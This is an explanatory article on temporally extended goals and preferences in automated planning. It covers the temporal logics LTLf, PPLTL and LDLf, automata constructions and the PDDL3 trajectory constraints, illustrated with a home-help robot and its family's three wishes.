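# Temporally Extended Goals and Preferences in AI Planning

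## Why a goal state is not enough

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out a course of action in advance. A planning program, or planner, receives a description of the present situation, a list of possible actions and a goal, and it searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a situation where the goal holds. In classical planning, the goal describes only the end of the plan. A *temporally extended goal* is a condition on the whole course of the plan, such as that one thing must happen before another or that something must never happen. A *temporally extended preference* is a condition of the same kind that a plan may violate, but doing so lowers the plan's quality.

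Researchers noticed early that an agent can reach its goal and still do the wrong thing. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagined a construction robot told to fill a pothole. The robot fills it but leaves a steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. They also imagined a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90 per cent and deletes irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. In both examples the damage is still there at the end, so a more detailed goal state would have ruled it out. The harder cases are plans that do something wrong along the way but end in a state that looks fine.

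### States, actions and trajectories

A planner describes the world with propositions, basic statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "the stove is on". A state is the set of propositions that are true at that moment, so *k* propositions allow 2^*k* states. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which make some propositions true and others false. The action leaves all other propositions unchanged.

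*Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti, 2022) defines a planning domain as a set of states, a set of actions, a function α that gives the actions α(*s*) available in state *s*, and a function *tr* that gives the possible successor states *tr*(*s*, *a*) after action *a*. In classical planning, *tr*(*s*, *a*) always has exactly one member. The planner also knows the initial state completely, and nothing changes unless the agent changes it.

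A plan is a sequence of actions *a*₀, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ₋₁. Taking *a*₀ in the initial state *s*₀ gives *s*₁, taking *a*₁ in *s*₁ gives *s*₂, and so on up to *s*ₙ. The sequence *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ is the plan's *trajectory*. In languages whose conditions refer to actions, the trajectory includes the actions too. A *final-state goal* is a condition on *s*ₙ alone, so the intermediate states matter only because the plan has to pass through them.

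A home-help robot looks after an elderly man, who is sitting at the kitchen table. The robot can reach the kitchen from its charging dock through either the hall or the nursery. Nine propositions describe the state: four for the robot's position (dock, hall, nursery, kitchen), and one each for "baby asleep", "stove on", "breakfast served", "medicine given" and "kitchen clean". At the start, the robot is at the dock, the baby is asleep, the stove is off and the kitchen is dirty. The robot can move between neighbouring rooms. In the kitchen, it can turn the stove on or off, give the medicine, and clean. If the stove is on, it can also cook breakfast there, which serves the meal and leaves the kitchen dirty. No action wakes the baby.

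The goal is that the medicine has been given and the kitchen is clean at the end. The shortest plans have four steps: go to the hall or the nursery, go to the kitchen, give the medicine, and clean the kitchen. None of them includes breakfast, and the goal doesn't distinguish between going through the hall and going through the nursery. A planner that looks for the shortest plan will return one of these plans.

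### Three wishes and three plans

The family has three wishes that the goal leaves out:

- **W1.** Breakfast comes before the medicine.
- **W2.** The robot never enters the nursery while the baby sleeps.
- **W3.** Whenever the robot turns the stove on, it later turns it off.

Each of the following plans reaches the goal, and each breaks exactly one wish.

| Step | Plan A (breaks W1) | Plan B (breaks W2) | Plan C (breaks W3) |
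|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to the hall | go to the nursery | go to the hall |
| 2 | go to the kitchen | go to the kitchen | go to the kitchen |
| 3 | give the medicine | turn the stove on | turn the stove on |
| 4 | turn the stove on | cook breakfast | cook breakfast |
| 5 | cook breakfast | turn the stove off | give the medicine |
| 6 | turn the stove off | give the medicine | clean the kitchen |
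| 7 | clean the kitchen | clean the kitchen | |

(A plan that keeps all three wishes exists as well: follow plan B, but go through the hall.)

Plans A and B end in the same state, with the robot in the kitchen, the baby asleep, breakfast served, the medicine given, the kitchen clean and the stove off. Any condition on the final state is therefore either true for both plans or false for both. It cannot capture W1, which plan A violates and plan B satisfies, or W2, where the reverse is true. This holds however many of the nine propositions the condition mentions.

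The family could, however, get W3 by adding "stove off" to the final-state goal, and plan C would then fail. The stove is off at the start, so if it is on at the end, the robot turned it on at some point and never turned it off afterwards. If it is off at the end, the robot turned it off after each time it turned it on. In some domains, then, a wish that seems to be about the course of events is equivalent to a condition on the final state.

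Weld and Etzioni similarly distinguished two kinds of constraint. Under *dont-disturb*, a condition that holds at the start must still hold after every action. Under *restore*, it may be broken during the plan but must hold again at the end, unless the goal requires the opposite. W3 amounts to restoring "stove off". W2 fits *dont-disturb*, with the condition "the robot is outside the nursery or the baby is awake". W1 does too, with the condition "the medicine is not yet given or breakfast is served". That works only because "medicine given" and "breakfast served" never become false again in this domain, so each state shows whether the medicine has been given and breakfast has been served.

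Neither kind of constraint can require that something happen along the way. Suppose the family also wants the robot to air the kitchen by opening the window at some point and closing it again. If we insert these two actions, one right after the other, into any plan without airing, the new plan still contains every state of the old one. A rule that checks states one at a time therefore cannot accept the new plan and reject the old one. Expressing this requirement takes a condition on the whole trajectory.

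One can still express all this in the final state by adding propositions that record earlier events. "Medicine came too early" starts false, and giving the medicine makes it true if breakfast has not been on the table yet. "Nursery disturbed" becomes true when the robot enters the nursery while the baby is asleep. No action makes either proposition false again. Plans A and B now end in different states, and a final-state goal that forbids both new facts rejects both plans.

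The drawback is that somebody has to invent a fact for every such wish and rewrite every action that affects it, and a family with different wishes needs a different description of the same house. Each added fact also doubles the number of possible states. Here the number rises from 512 to 2,048, though the robot can reach only a small part of them. Researchers have since automated the rewriting. De Giacomo and colleagues, for example, translate a goal about the past into extra facts that record whether its key parts are true, so an ordinary planner can check the goal in the current state.

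### Rules and wishes

So far, W1 to W3 could be either hard or soft constraints. A plan that violates a hard constraint is invalid, while one that violates a soft constraint is valid but worse. This distinction matters as much as the one between a plan's final state and its course. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) defines a soft constraint as a condition that the user would like to see satisfied but is prepared to give up because it costs too much or conflicts with something else.

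Both hard and soft constraints can concern either the final state or the whole trajectory. Among Gerevini and Long's examples, the rule that a fragile block can never have anything on top of it reads as a hard constraint on the trajectory. The preference that every aeroplane in a fleet gets some use is a soft constraint on the trajectory, while the preference that all trucks are clean and back where they started at the end of the plan is a soft constraint on the final state. Gerevini and Long also allow hard constraints that apply to a whole domain for reasons other than physics, such as legal requirements and operating procedures. For example, a household may want to forbid the robot from entering the nursery during any task, even though it is physically able to.

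Suppose the hall is blocked, so the only way to the kitchen leads past the sleeping baby. If W2 is hard, no acceptable plan exists and the man gets no medicine. If W2 is soft, no plan is better than plan B. Neither choice is right in general, so the family has to say which it means. Weld and Etzioni used a fixed order of priority. In present terms, their *dont-disturb* constraints are hard and override the goal, so the agent refuses the task if it has to. Their *restore* constraints are soft, and the goal overrides them. The planner first looks for a plan that reaches the goal safely, then tries to clean up, skipping any cleanup it can't manage.

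A goal sorts plans into acceptable and unacceptable, and preferences rank the acceptable ones. *Specifying and computing preferred plans* (Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith, 2011) gives the example of Claire, who is tired and hungry and whose goal is to be at home and fed. She can achieve this goal by cooking, ordering take-out or going to a restaurant. When she is tired, she likes take-out best, then cooking if she doesn't have to go out for ingredients, then the restaurant, and lastly cooking after a trip to the shop. A final-state goal can't distinguish between these options. A hard constraint wouldn't capture her preferences either, because she would rather go to the shop than stay hungry.

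Ranking plans raises a problem that accepting or rejecting them does not. Plan A keeps W2 and W3, plan B keeps W1 and W3, and plan C keeps W1 and W2. A plan that keeps all three wishes is clearly better than any of these, but each of A, B and C breaks a wish that the other two keep. To rank them, the planner needs to know how much each wish matters and needs a rule for combining this information, called the *aggregation* rule. Most people would put the stove first, but a planner cannot work that out from the wording of W1 to W3.

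Ranking plans also makes the search harder. With hard constraints, a planner can stop at the first plan that satisfies them, but to be sure that a plan is the best one, it may in the worst case have to examine every plan. Weld and Etzioni gave this as a reason to prefer constraints to a general measure of utility. The added computation doesn't remove the need for ranking, however. Baier and McIlraith (2008) observe in *Planning with Preferences* that in most real applications many plans reach the goal and users care which one they get.

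### From the 1990s to the present

Classical planning treats a goal as a set of desirable final states, and a plan is correct if it ends in one of them. In 1996, Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza proposed a more general view, in which a goal is a set of desirable *sequences* of states and a plan is correct if its trajectory belongs to the set. A classical goal is then the set of all sequences whose last state is desirable. Because a set of sequences is normally infinite and can't be listed, Bacchus and Kabanza described it with a formula of temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "until". Their planner checked the formula step by step as it extended a plan.

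Ten years later the idea entered the field's standard language, PDDL (the Planning Domain Definition Language), which researchers use to give different planners the same problems. Gerevini and Long designed a new version, PDDL3, for the fifth International Planning Competition in 2006. In PDDL3 a plan is valid only if its whole trajectory satisfies the goal, not just its last state as before. They added preferences because the language had no good way to express what makes one plan better than another. In problems without numerical quantities, the only available measure of quality was the size of the plan. The organisers' description of the language, IPC-5's *PDDL3.0*, notes that a planner can seldom satisfy all the preferences, so it must also find the best subset it can achieve, often within a time limit. The competition had a track for planning with preferences, and several groups built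 planners for such problems around then. Baier, Bacchus and McIlraith, in *A Heuristic Search Approach to Planning with Temporally Extended Preferences*, proposed a method that turns preferences about the trajectory into preferences about the final state, much as the remembering facts do for W1 and W2.

Trajectory goals have since spread beyond classical planning, including to synthesis, the automatic construction of a controller from a logical specification. *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2015) studies a version in which the agent controls some propositions and its environment controls the rest. The agent needs a strategy, a rule for choosing what to do next based on what has happened so far, that makes the specification true whatever the environment does. The paper shows that planning with uncertain but observable outcomes is a special case of this problem,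 and remains one with temporally extended goals if the plan must eventually end. In the robot's house, this would cover a baby who may wake or fall asleep at any moment.

Temporal logic can also describe rewards. By 1996, Bacchus and colleagues were using it for rewards that depend on an agent's history. For example, a robot that gives medicine might earn a reward only if breakfast came first. De Giacomo and colleagues cite work from 2019 that applied temporal logic on finite trajectories to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error.

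## Temporal logic over finite trajectories

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the best-known temporal logic for describing sets of trajectories. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for specifying concurrent programs. Such programs may run forever, so LTL formulas describe infinite sequences of states. Plans are finite, but planning researchers applied LTL to them for years with little discussion of the difference. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), De Giacomo and Vardi analyzed how restricting LTL to finite sequences changes the logic. The finite version is called LTLf, *linear temporal logic on finite traces*, where "trace" is another word for trajectory.

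### The operators of LTLf

LTLf formulas combine propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and two temporal operators, next (X) and until (U). "Or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) are abbreviations, as in ordinary logic. Take a trajectory *s*₀, …, *s*ₙ. Whether a formula is true depends on the position *i* from which one looks:

- A proposition is true at *i* if it is true in the state *s*ᵢ.
- `¬φ` is true at *i* if φ is not, and `φ ∧ ψ` is true if both parts are.
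- `X φ` is true at *i* if there is a next state (*i* < *n*) and φ is true at *i* + 1.
- `φ U ψ` is true at *i* if ψ is true at some position *j* between *i* and *n*, and φ is true at every position from *i* up to but not including *j*.

A trajectory satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0. Four more operators are shorthand for combinations of these:

- *Eventually*, `F φ`, stands for `true U φ`: φ is true now or later.
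- *Always*, `G φ`, stands for `¬F ¬φ`: φ is true from now to the end.
- *Weak next*, `N φ`, stands for `¬X ¬φ`: φ is true in the next state if there is one.
- *Release*, `φ R ψ`, stands for `¬(¬φ U ¬ψ)`: ψ is true up to and including the first position where φ is true, or to the end if φ never becomes true.

With short names for the propositions, the family's three wishes become:

- **W1.** `breakfast R ¬medicine`
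- **W2.** `G ¬(nursery ∧ asleep)`
- **W3.** `G (stove → F ¬stove)`

W1 allows no medicine up to and including the first state in which breakfast is on the table. If breakfast is never served, the medicine must never be given. A plan that never gives the medicine satisfies W1 whether or not breakfast is served. In their 2022 paper, De Giacomo and colleagues translate the rule "*a* precedes *b*" from DECLARE, a language for business processes, as the looser formula `(¬b U a) ∨ G ¬b`, which lets *a* and *b* become true in the same state. The difference doesn't matter for the robot because no single action both serves breakfast and gives the medicine.

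The formula for W2 forbids *being* in the nursery with a sleeping baby, whereas the family spoke of *entering*. The literal version is `G ¬(¬nursery ∧ X (nursery ∧ asleep))`. The two formulas would differ if the baby could fall asleep while the robot was in the room. In this house the baby sleeps throughout and the robot starts at its dock, so the same trajectories satisfy both.

W1 is easiest to evaluate by working backwards from the last position of a plan. `φ R ψ` is true at a position if ψ is true there and at least one of the following holds: φ is true there, `φ R ψ` is true at the next position, or there is no next position. The table evaluates W1 this way for plan A, which gives the medicine first, and plan B, which serves breakfast first.

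| State | A: breakfast / medicine | A: W1 from here | B: breakfast / medicine | B: W1 from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | no / no | false | no / no | true |
| 3 | no / yes | false | no / no | true |
| 4 | no / yes | false | yes / no | true |
| 5 | yes / yes | false | yes / no | true |
| 6 and 7 | yes / yes | false | yes / yes | false |

In states 7 and 6 of plan B, the man has had his medicine, so `¬medicine` is false and so is the whole formula. In states 5 and 4, `breakfast` is true and `medicine` is false, so the formula is true. Both are false in state 3, so the formula takes its value from state 4. The earlier states take their values from the next state in the same way, which makes the formula true in state 0. In plan A, `medicine` is already true in state 3, so the formula is false there and in each earlier state. The false values at the end of plan B don't affect the result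 because only the value in state 0 counts.

The same operators can describe the house. De Giacomo and Vardi treat each action as a proposition that is true in the state the action produces. For cooking, `G (X cook → (kitchen ∧ stove))` gives the preconditions and `G (X cook → X (breakfast ∧ ¬clean))` the effects, and a further formula keeps everything else unchanged. A plan exists exactly when some finite trajectory satisfies such formulas for all actions, along with formulas for the initial state, the goal and the rule of one action per step. Checking whether an LTLf formula is satisfiable is therefore at least as hard as classical planning. Both problems are PSPACE-complete, meaning that they can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input and are at least as hard as any other problem that can be solved this way.

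### What changes when the trajectory ends

On an infinite trajectory every state has a successor, so `¬X φ` and `X ¬φ` mean the same thing, and X and N need not be distinguished. In the last state of a finite trajectory, `X φ` is false for every φ, and `N φ` is true for every φ. The formula `N false` is therefore true only in the last state and can be used to define *last*. `G X true` is true of exactly the infinite trajectories.

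Suppose a rule requires the robot to leave the nursery one step after it gets there. The formula `G (nursery → X ¬nursery)` uses strong next, X, and rejects a plan that ends in the nursery. `G (nursery → N ¬nursery)` uses weak next, N, and accepts the plan because there is no next step at which the robot could have broken the rule. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues, 2026) also uses these symbols, but *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (De Giacomo, Hagemeier and colleagues, 2026) uses X for weak next.

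On an infinite trajectory, `G F p`, "always eventually *p*", means that *p* is true infinitely often. On a finite one, it means only that *p* is true in the last state. "Always" includes the last position, and from there "eventually" can only refer to the last state, so *p* must be true in it. Conversely, if *p* is true in the last state, then every position has a *p* at or after it. On finite trajectories, `G F p` and `F G p`, "from some point on, always *p*", are therefore both equivalent to `F (last ∧ p)`, a final-state goal. De Giacomo and Vardi conclude that nesting "always" and "eventually" directly is pointless in LTLf. In LTL, up to three levels of such nesting still give different meanings.

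Nesting G and F through an "if" can, in general, express more than a condition on the final state, but in W3 it doesn't, because `G (stove → F ¬stove)` is true exactly when the stove is off in the last state. If the family had instead asked for the kitchen to be clean at some point after every use of the stove, `G (stove → F clean)`, no condition on the final state would be equivalent. A robot that switches the stove on and off and never cleans breaks this rule, but it can end in the same state as a robot that follows the rule by never touching the stove.

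### Looking back from the end

Since a finite trajectory has a last state, formulas can also be evaluated backward from that state, as in pure-past linear temporal logic (PPLTL). PPLTL formulas refer only to the present and the past, and a trajectory satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the last position. The basic operators are the past counterparts of next and until.

- `Y φ` ("yesterday") is true at *i* if *i* ≥ 1 and φ is true at *i* − 1.
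- `φ S ψ` ("since") is true at *i* if ψ is true at some position *k* ≤ *i*, and φ is true at every position after *k*, up to and including *i*.
- `O φ` ("once") stands for `true S φ`: φ is true now or was true earlier.
- `H φ` ("historically") stands for `¬O ¬φ`: φ is true now and has been all along.

W1 becomes `H (medicine → Y O breakfast)`, which means that whenever the medicine has been given, breakfast was served at an earlier step. No proposition records whether the man ate it. Without the H at the front, the formula would be evaluated only at the last state, and plan A would satisfy it because breakfast had been served by then, though not before the medicine. W2 is `H ¬(nursery ∧ asleep)`, and W3 is `¬stove`, because a PPLTL formula without temporal operators depends only on the last state.

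Some conditions are more natural to express with past operators. De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, in *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2020), give the example of a robot that has finished its task and has stayed in clean areas since its decontamination: `TaskDone ∧ (InCleanArea S Decontaminated)`. They also warn against simply replacing each past operator with its future counterpart, because the resulting formula is about the *reversed* trajectory. For example, "I have a permit that I got earlier" becomes "I will get a permit later", which no longer requires someone already in the room to have a permit.

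### Tasks that never end

Some jobs have no last state. For example, the family may want the robot to keep returning to its dock for as long as it is in service. No finite trajectory can show whether it will, because after any finite stretch of behaviour the robot could either keep returning or stop.

LTL can express this wish, but LTL formulas are notoriously difficult to turn into deterministic automata, which many algorithms need. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) therefore keeps the finite logics and adds quantifiers over *prefixes*, the finite beginnings of an infinite trajectory. Each quantifier applies to a formula Φ, which comes from LTLf in LTLf+ and from PPLTL in PPLTL+.

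| Form | Φ is true of | Example in PPLTL+ |
|---|---|---|
| `∀Φ` | every prefix | `∀ ¬(nursery ∧ asleep)`: the robot never disturbs the baby |
| `∃Φ` | at least one prefix | `∃ medicine`: the man gets his medicine at some point |
| `∀∃Φ` | infinitely many prefixes | `∀∃ dock`: the robot keeps coming back to its dock |
| `∃∀Φ` | all but finitely many prefixes | `∃∀ ¬stove`: at some point the stove goes off for good |

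One can combine such formulas with "and", "or" and "not". In LTLf+ the dock rule is `∀∃ F (dock ∧ last)`. The inner formula requires dock to hold in the last state, which is all that `G F dock` requires over a finite trajectory. The prefix `∀∃` requires the inner formula to hold for infinitely many prefixes of the trajectory, each with its own last state, so dock must hold infinitely often, as the rule originally meant.

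An ordinary finite goal needs only `∃`. Combinations of `∀` and `∃` alone form the class of *obligations*, which cannot express the dock rule but cover many of the specifications people write. De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) counted 25 obligations among the 55 patterns in a well-known catalogue of specifications, and 13 among 25 formulas that other researchers had gathered from the literature.

LTLf+ and PPLTL+ have exactly the expressive power of LTL. Aminof and colleagues proved this without giving a practical way to convert an LTL formula, and Weinhuber and colleagues supplied the first translation. It begins by rewriting the formula into a normal form, which can be exponentially longer, and the remaining steps take time proportional to the length of that form. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) uses the new logics to express objectives in Markov decision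 processes, where actions have random outcomes. The new logics improve on LTL in synthesis, which the later discussion of uncertain outcomes covers, but not in checking whether any infinite trajectory satisfies a given formula. That check takes polynomial memory for LTL and PPLTL+ but can take exponential memory for LTLf+.

### From a formula to an automaton

A planner needs some way to check a formula while the plan grows, and an automaton provides one. It reads the trajectory one state at a time and accepts or rejects it at the end. The automaton for W1 has three states of its own, which are not states of the house:

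```
                     breakfast, no medicine
                  +--------------------------->  (( kept ))
                  |
start --> (( undecided ))
                  |
                  +--------------------------->  ( broken )
                            medicine
```

Double brackets mark the accepting states. The automaton stays in "undecided" until it reads breakfast or medicine, and it never leaves "kept" or "broken". On plan A it moves to "broken" when it reads state 3, and on plan B it moves to "kept" at state 4. "Undecided" is an accepting state because a plan that gives no medicine doesn't violate W1. "Broken" serves the same purpose as the handmade proposition "medicine came too early", but a mechanical procedure derives it from the formula.

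This automaton is *deterministic*, meaning that the current state and the input fix the next state. A *nondeterministic* automaton may have several possible next states, and it accepts if at least one series of choices ends in an accepting state. It can need far fewer states than a deterministic one. For example, to check that the stove was on exactly ten steps before the end of a trajectory, a nondeterministic automaton can guess which trajectory state is the right one and then count to ten, which takes 12 automaton states. A deterministic automaton has to store whether the stove was on in each of the latest eleven trajectory states, because the trajectory may end at any step. This takes 2¹¹ = 2,048 automaton states.

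For any LTLf formula, the construction starts from its subformulas, the smaller formulas inside it. At any moment, the rest of the trajectory must satisfy some set of these subformulas, and there may be several sets that would suffice. Each state of a nondeterministic automaton represents one such set, so with *m* subformulas the automaton needs up to about 2^*m* states. A deterministic automaton has to track all the sets that are still possible, which can take up to 2^(2^*m*) states. For *m* = 5, that is 32 states compared with more than four billion. These are worst cases, and the automaton for W1 is small, but no method can avoid the double exponential for every formula.

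A PPLTL formula can be translated into a deterministic automaton of only single-exponential size. Because the formula refers only to the past and present, each subformula is either true or false at the latest state, and its value can be computed from that state and the values one step earlier. For example, `φ S ψ` is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and `φ S ψ` was true one step ago. The automaton stores one truth value per subformula, so a formula with *m* subformulas needs about 2^*m* states.

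LTLf and PPLTL have the same expressive power, so any LTLf formula can be translated into PPLTL to get the smaller automaton. But the best translation method in the 2020 survey by De Giacomo and colleagues can produce a formula triply exponential in the size of the original, in either direction, and they left open whether a better method exists. Aminof and colleagues report that translation is at least exponential in the worst case. Some conditions have exponentially shorter formulas in LTLf, others in PPLTL. De Giacomo and colleagues recommend PPLTL for conditions that one can state briefly in the past tense to begin with, which is true of all three of the robot's wishes. The choice matters less in classical planning, where a nondeterministic automaton is enough.

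### What the logics can and cannot express

LTLf can express exactly the conditions that can be written in first-order logic with variables for positions in the trajectory, the relation "earlier than", and a predicate for each proposition. W1 in this form is `∀x (medicine(x) → ∃y (y < x ∧ breakfast(y)))`. Translating LTLf into first-order logic is easy, because the clauses that define next and until are already stated in terms of positions. Dov Gabbay and colleagues proved in 1980 that the reverse translation is also always possible. PPLTL has the same expressive power as LTLf, so the same characterisation applies to it.

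LTLf, like first-order logic over finite sequences, cannot require a condition to hold at every even step while leaving the odd steps unconstrained. De Giacomo and Vardi trace this limitation to work by Pierre Wolper in 1983. Suppose each state stands for one day, starting with day 0, and *p* means that a man takes a certain tablet. His doctor wants *p* on every even day and doesn't care about the odd ones. Now consider trajectories on which the man misses exactly one day, day *k*. These break the doctor's rule only when *k* is even. But no formula of a given size can distinguish a sufficiently long run of identical days from a run that is one day longer. For large *k*, the formula therefore has the same truth value whether he misses day *k* or day *k* + 1, so it cannot express the rule.

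Strict alternation, with a tablet on even days and none on odd days, can be expressed as `p ∧ G (p → N ¬p) ∧ G (¬p → N p)`. Here *p* records whether the day is even or odd. The difficulty arises when the odd days are left unconstrained, because then nothing in the state records this. One remedy is to add a proposition `even` that flips at every step and write `G (even → p)`, but this changes the domain to express a single preference.

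Another remedy is to use a stronger logic. De Giacomo and Vardi proposed *linear dynamic logic on finite traces* (LDLf), which combines LTLf with regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. The pattern `true; true` matches any two consecutive steps, and a star means "repeated any number of times, including none". The formula `⟨ρ⟩φ` means that φ is true at the end of *some* stretch of the trajectory that starts at the current step and matches the pattern ρ, and `[ρ]φ` means that φ is true at the end of *every* such stretch. *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2018) describes the corresponding operators for infinite trajectories as "eventually" and "always" with a guard, and this is a good way to read the LDLf operators too. The doctor's rule is `[(true; true)*] p`, which means that *p* is true after any even number of steps.

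LDLf can express every condition that a finite automaton can check. These conditions correspond to the regular languages, which are also the languages definable in monadic second-order logic, an extension of first-order logic with variables for sets of positions. The extra expressive power does not raise the theoretical complexity of satisfiability, which remains PSPACE-complete. In *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, Smith and Vardi (2025) argue that the earlier method for checking linear dynamic logic doesn't apply to some LDLf formulas. Their variant replaces LDLf's regular expressions with nondeterministic automata. It has the same expressive power, and its satisfiability can be checked in polynomial space.

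LDLf still cannot compare two counts that have no upper bound, such as visits to the hall and visits to the nursery. None of these logics can express that, at every moment, the robot *could* have returned to its dock, because a trajectory contains only what happened, not what else was possible. De Giacomo and Vardi make the same observation about preconditions. A formula can require that an action happens only when its precondition is true, but it cannot require that the action is available whenever the precondition is true.

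So far every formula has used fixed propositions, and W1 has been about one man. In a care home with forty residents, it is easier to write `∀x H (medicine(x) → Y O breakfast(x))`, where *x* ranges over the residents. The variable ensures that the breakfast and the medicine belong to the *same* person. As long as the set of residents is finite and known, the quantifier adds no expressive power, because one can write out forty copies of W1 and join them with "and". It does make the formula shorter and reusable, since the same line works for a home with ten residents or a hundred. But a single deterministic automaton for all forty copies still needs many states. Until somebody's W1 is broken, it has to record whether each resident's wish is undecided or kept, which gives 2⁴⁰ combinations, more than a trillion.

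The order of quantifiers and temporal operators matters too. `∃x G home(x)` means one particular carer stays in the building the whole time, while `G ∃x home(x)` allows the carers to take turns. For two carers, the formulas expand to `G home₁ ∨ G home₂` and `G (home₁ ∨ home₂)`. If new people could arrive during a plan, there would be no fixed list to expand, and the quantifiers could express conditions that no single propositional formula captures.

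## Hard and soft trajectory constraints in PDDL3

PDDL3 has ten fixed operators, whereas LTLf lets users combine its operators freely. PDDL3 also lets users assign a penalty for violating a constraint. *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2005) defined both features for the teams about to enter the 2006 competition.

A PDDL3 trajectory pairs each state with the time at which the plan reaches it. Gerevini and Long write it as ⟨(*S*₀, 0), (*S*₁, *t*₁), …, (*S*ₙ, *t*ₙ)⟩. All effects that occur at the same moment form one *happening*, and each happening produces the next state.

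### The ten operators

| Operator | A plan satisfies it if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `(at end φ)` | φ is true in the last state | The kitchen is clean when the robot finishes. |
| `(always φ)` | φ is true in every state | The robot is never in the nursery with a sleeping baby (W2). |
| `(sometime φ)` | φ is true in at least one state | The kitchen window is open at some point. |
| `(at-most-once φ)` | φ is true in at most one unbroken run of states | The robot visits the hall no more than once, however long it stays. |
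| `(sometime-after φ ψ)` | whenever φ is true, ψ is true in that state or a later one | If the stove is on, it is off later (W3). |
| `(sometime-before φ ψ)` | whenever φ is true, ψ was true in an earlier state | Breakfast comes before the medicine (W1). |
| `(within t φ)` | φ is true in some state that the plan reaches by time *t* | Breakfast is on the table within 30 minutes. |
| `(always-within t φ ψ)` | whenever φ is true, ψ is true in that state or in one at most *t* later | If the stove is on, it is off within 20 minutes. |
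| `(hold-during t₁ t₂ φ)` | φ is true from *t*₁ up to, but not including, *t*₂ | The robot stays at its dock from minute 60 to minute 90. |
| `(hold-after t φ)` | φ is true after time *t* | The house is quiet after minute 120. |

`sometime-before` takes the later event as its first argument, which is easy to get wrong. W1 is `(sometime-before medicine breakfast)`. The earlier event must occur in a strictly earlier state, whereas `sometime-after` allows both conditions to become true in the same state. If the man has already had his medicine when the plan starts, no plan can satisfy W1.

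A goal condition without a temporal operator means `at end`, so goals written for earlier versions of PDDL keep their meaning. In LTLf, by contrast, a proposition without a temporal operator refers to the first state.

The numbers in the timed operators are clock times, except in domains whose actions have no duration, where Gerevini and Long count happenings. Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala (2024), in *Dealing with Numeric and Metric Time Constraints in PDDL3*, always count states, because they work only with instantaneous actions. The same plan can satisfy a constraint under one reading and violate it under the other. Suppose that moving to the next room and switching the stove on each take one minute, and that cooking takes 15. In plan B breakfast is on the table in state 4, which the robot reaches at minute 18. `(within 10 breakfast)` is then false if the 10 means minutes but true if it means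 states.

The last operator, `hold-after`, has a deeper problem because its encoding is weaker than its description in words. Gerevini and Long treat `hold-during` and `hold-after` as shorthand that uses *timed initial literals*, facts that change at a preset time whatever the agent does. For `hold-during`, they introduce a dummy fact *d* that is true from *t*₁ to *t*₂ and require `(always (implies d φ))`. For `hold-after`, *d* becomes true at time *t* and stays true, and the constraint is `(sometime-after d φ)`. Because *d* is still true in the last state, φ must be true there, which also satisfies the constraint for every earlier state. For any plan that runs past *t*, the encoding is therefore equivalent to `(at end φ)`.

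Later authors have read the operator in two other ways. According to the community handbook page *Domain* (Green, ChrisE2018 and Dolejsi), φ must stay true at all times after *t*. Bonassi and colleagues' 2024 definition requires φ to be true in only one state after *t*, or in the last state if the plan is too short. If the robot vacuums at minute 130 and stops at minute 140, it breaks "quiet after minute 120" only under the handbook's reading. A family that wants unbroken silence can avoid the ambiguity by defining a timed fact `night` and writing `(always (implies night quiet))`.

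### No operator inside another

Gerevini, Haslum and colleagues' *BNF Grammar of PDDL3.0* requires the arguments of a temporal operator to be formulas about a single state. Users can join constraints with "and" or put "forall" in front of them, but they cannot nest temporal operators. Some of the ten operators stand for nested formulas that people often need. For example, `(sometime-after φ ψ)` means `(always (implies φ (sometime ψ)))`.

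Gerevini and Long justified the ban on nesting on practical grounds, since the features were new to most of the competing teams, who had little time to adapt their planners, and many interesting goals could be expressed without nesting. The ready-made operators also save users from some mistakes. For example, Gerevini and Long's own nested version of `at-most-once`, `(always (implies φ (until φ (always (not φ)))))`, requires φ to become false again, so it rejects a plan that ends while φ is still true for the first time. Their definition of the operator accepts such a plan.

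One requirement that had to be left out is that every time a truck arrives at the depot, it must stay there until loaded. This needs `until` inside `always`, which the untimed operators cannot replace. Suppose one truck repeats the same round three times: on the road empty, at the depot empty, at the depot loaded, on the road loaded. A second truck does the same, except that in the middle round it breaks the rule by leaving the depot empty and then returning to be loaded. Both trajectories contain the same four states, and these first appear in the same order and last appear in the same order. Any condition true in some but not all of these states holds during at least two separate stretches of each trajectory. `always`, `sometime`, `at-most-once`, `sometime-before`, `sometime-after` and `at end` depend only on these properties, so every constraint built from them has the same truth value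 for both trucks.

Gerevini and Long also left out "next" because, when several things happen at once, the next state may differ from the current one only in some irrelevant detail, such as a light going on in another room. They thought a deadline set with `always-within` was usually closer to what people mean.

### Preferences and the plan metric

A constraint is hard unless the user marks it as a preference. A preference can have a name, and the expression `(is-violated name)` gives the number of preferences with that name that the plan violates. The *plan metric* is a formula that computes a plan's overall quality, and it can combine these counts with other quantities such as time or fuel. The family could write its three wishes like this:

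```
(:constraints (and
   (preference w1 (sometime-before (medicine) (breakfast)))
   (preference w2 (always (not (and (nursery) (asleep)))))
   (preference w3 (sometime-after (stove) (not (stove))))))

(:metric minimize (+ (* 5  (is-violated w1))
                     (* 3  (is-violated w2))
                     (* 10 (is-violated w3))))
```

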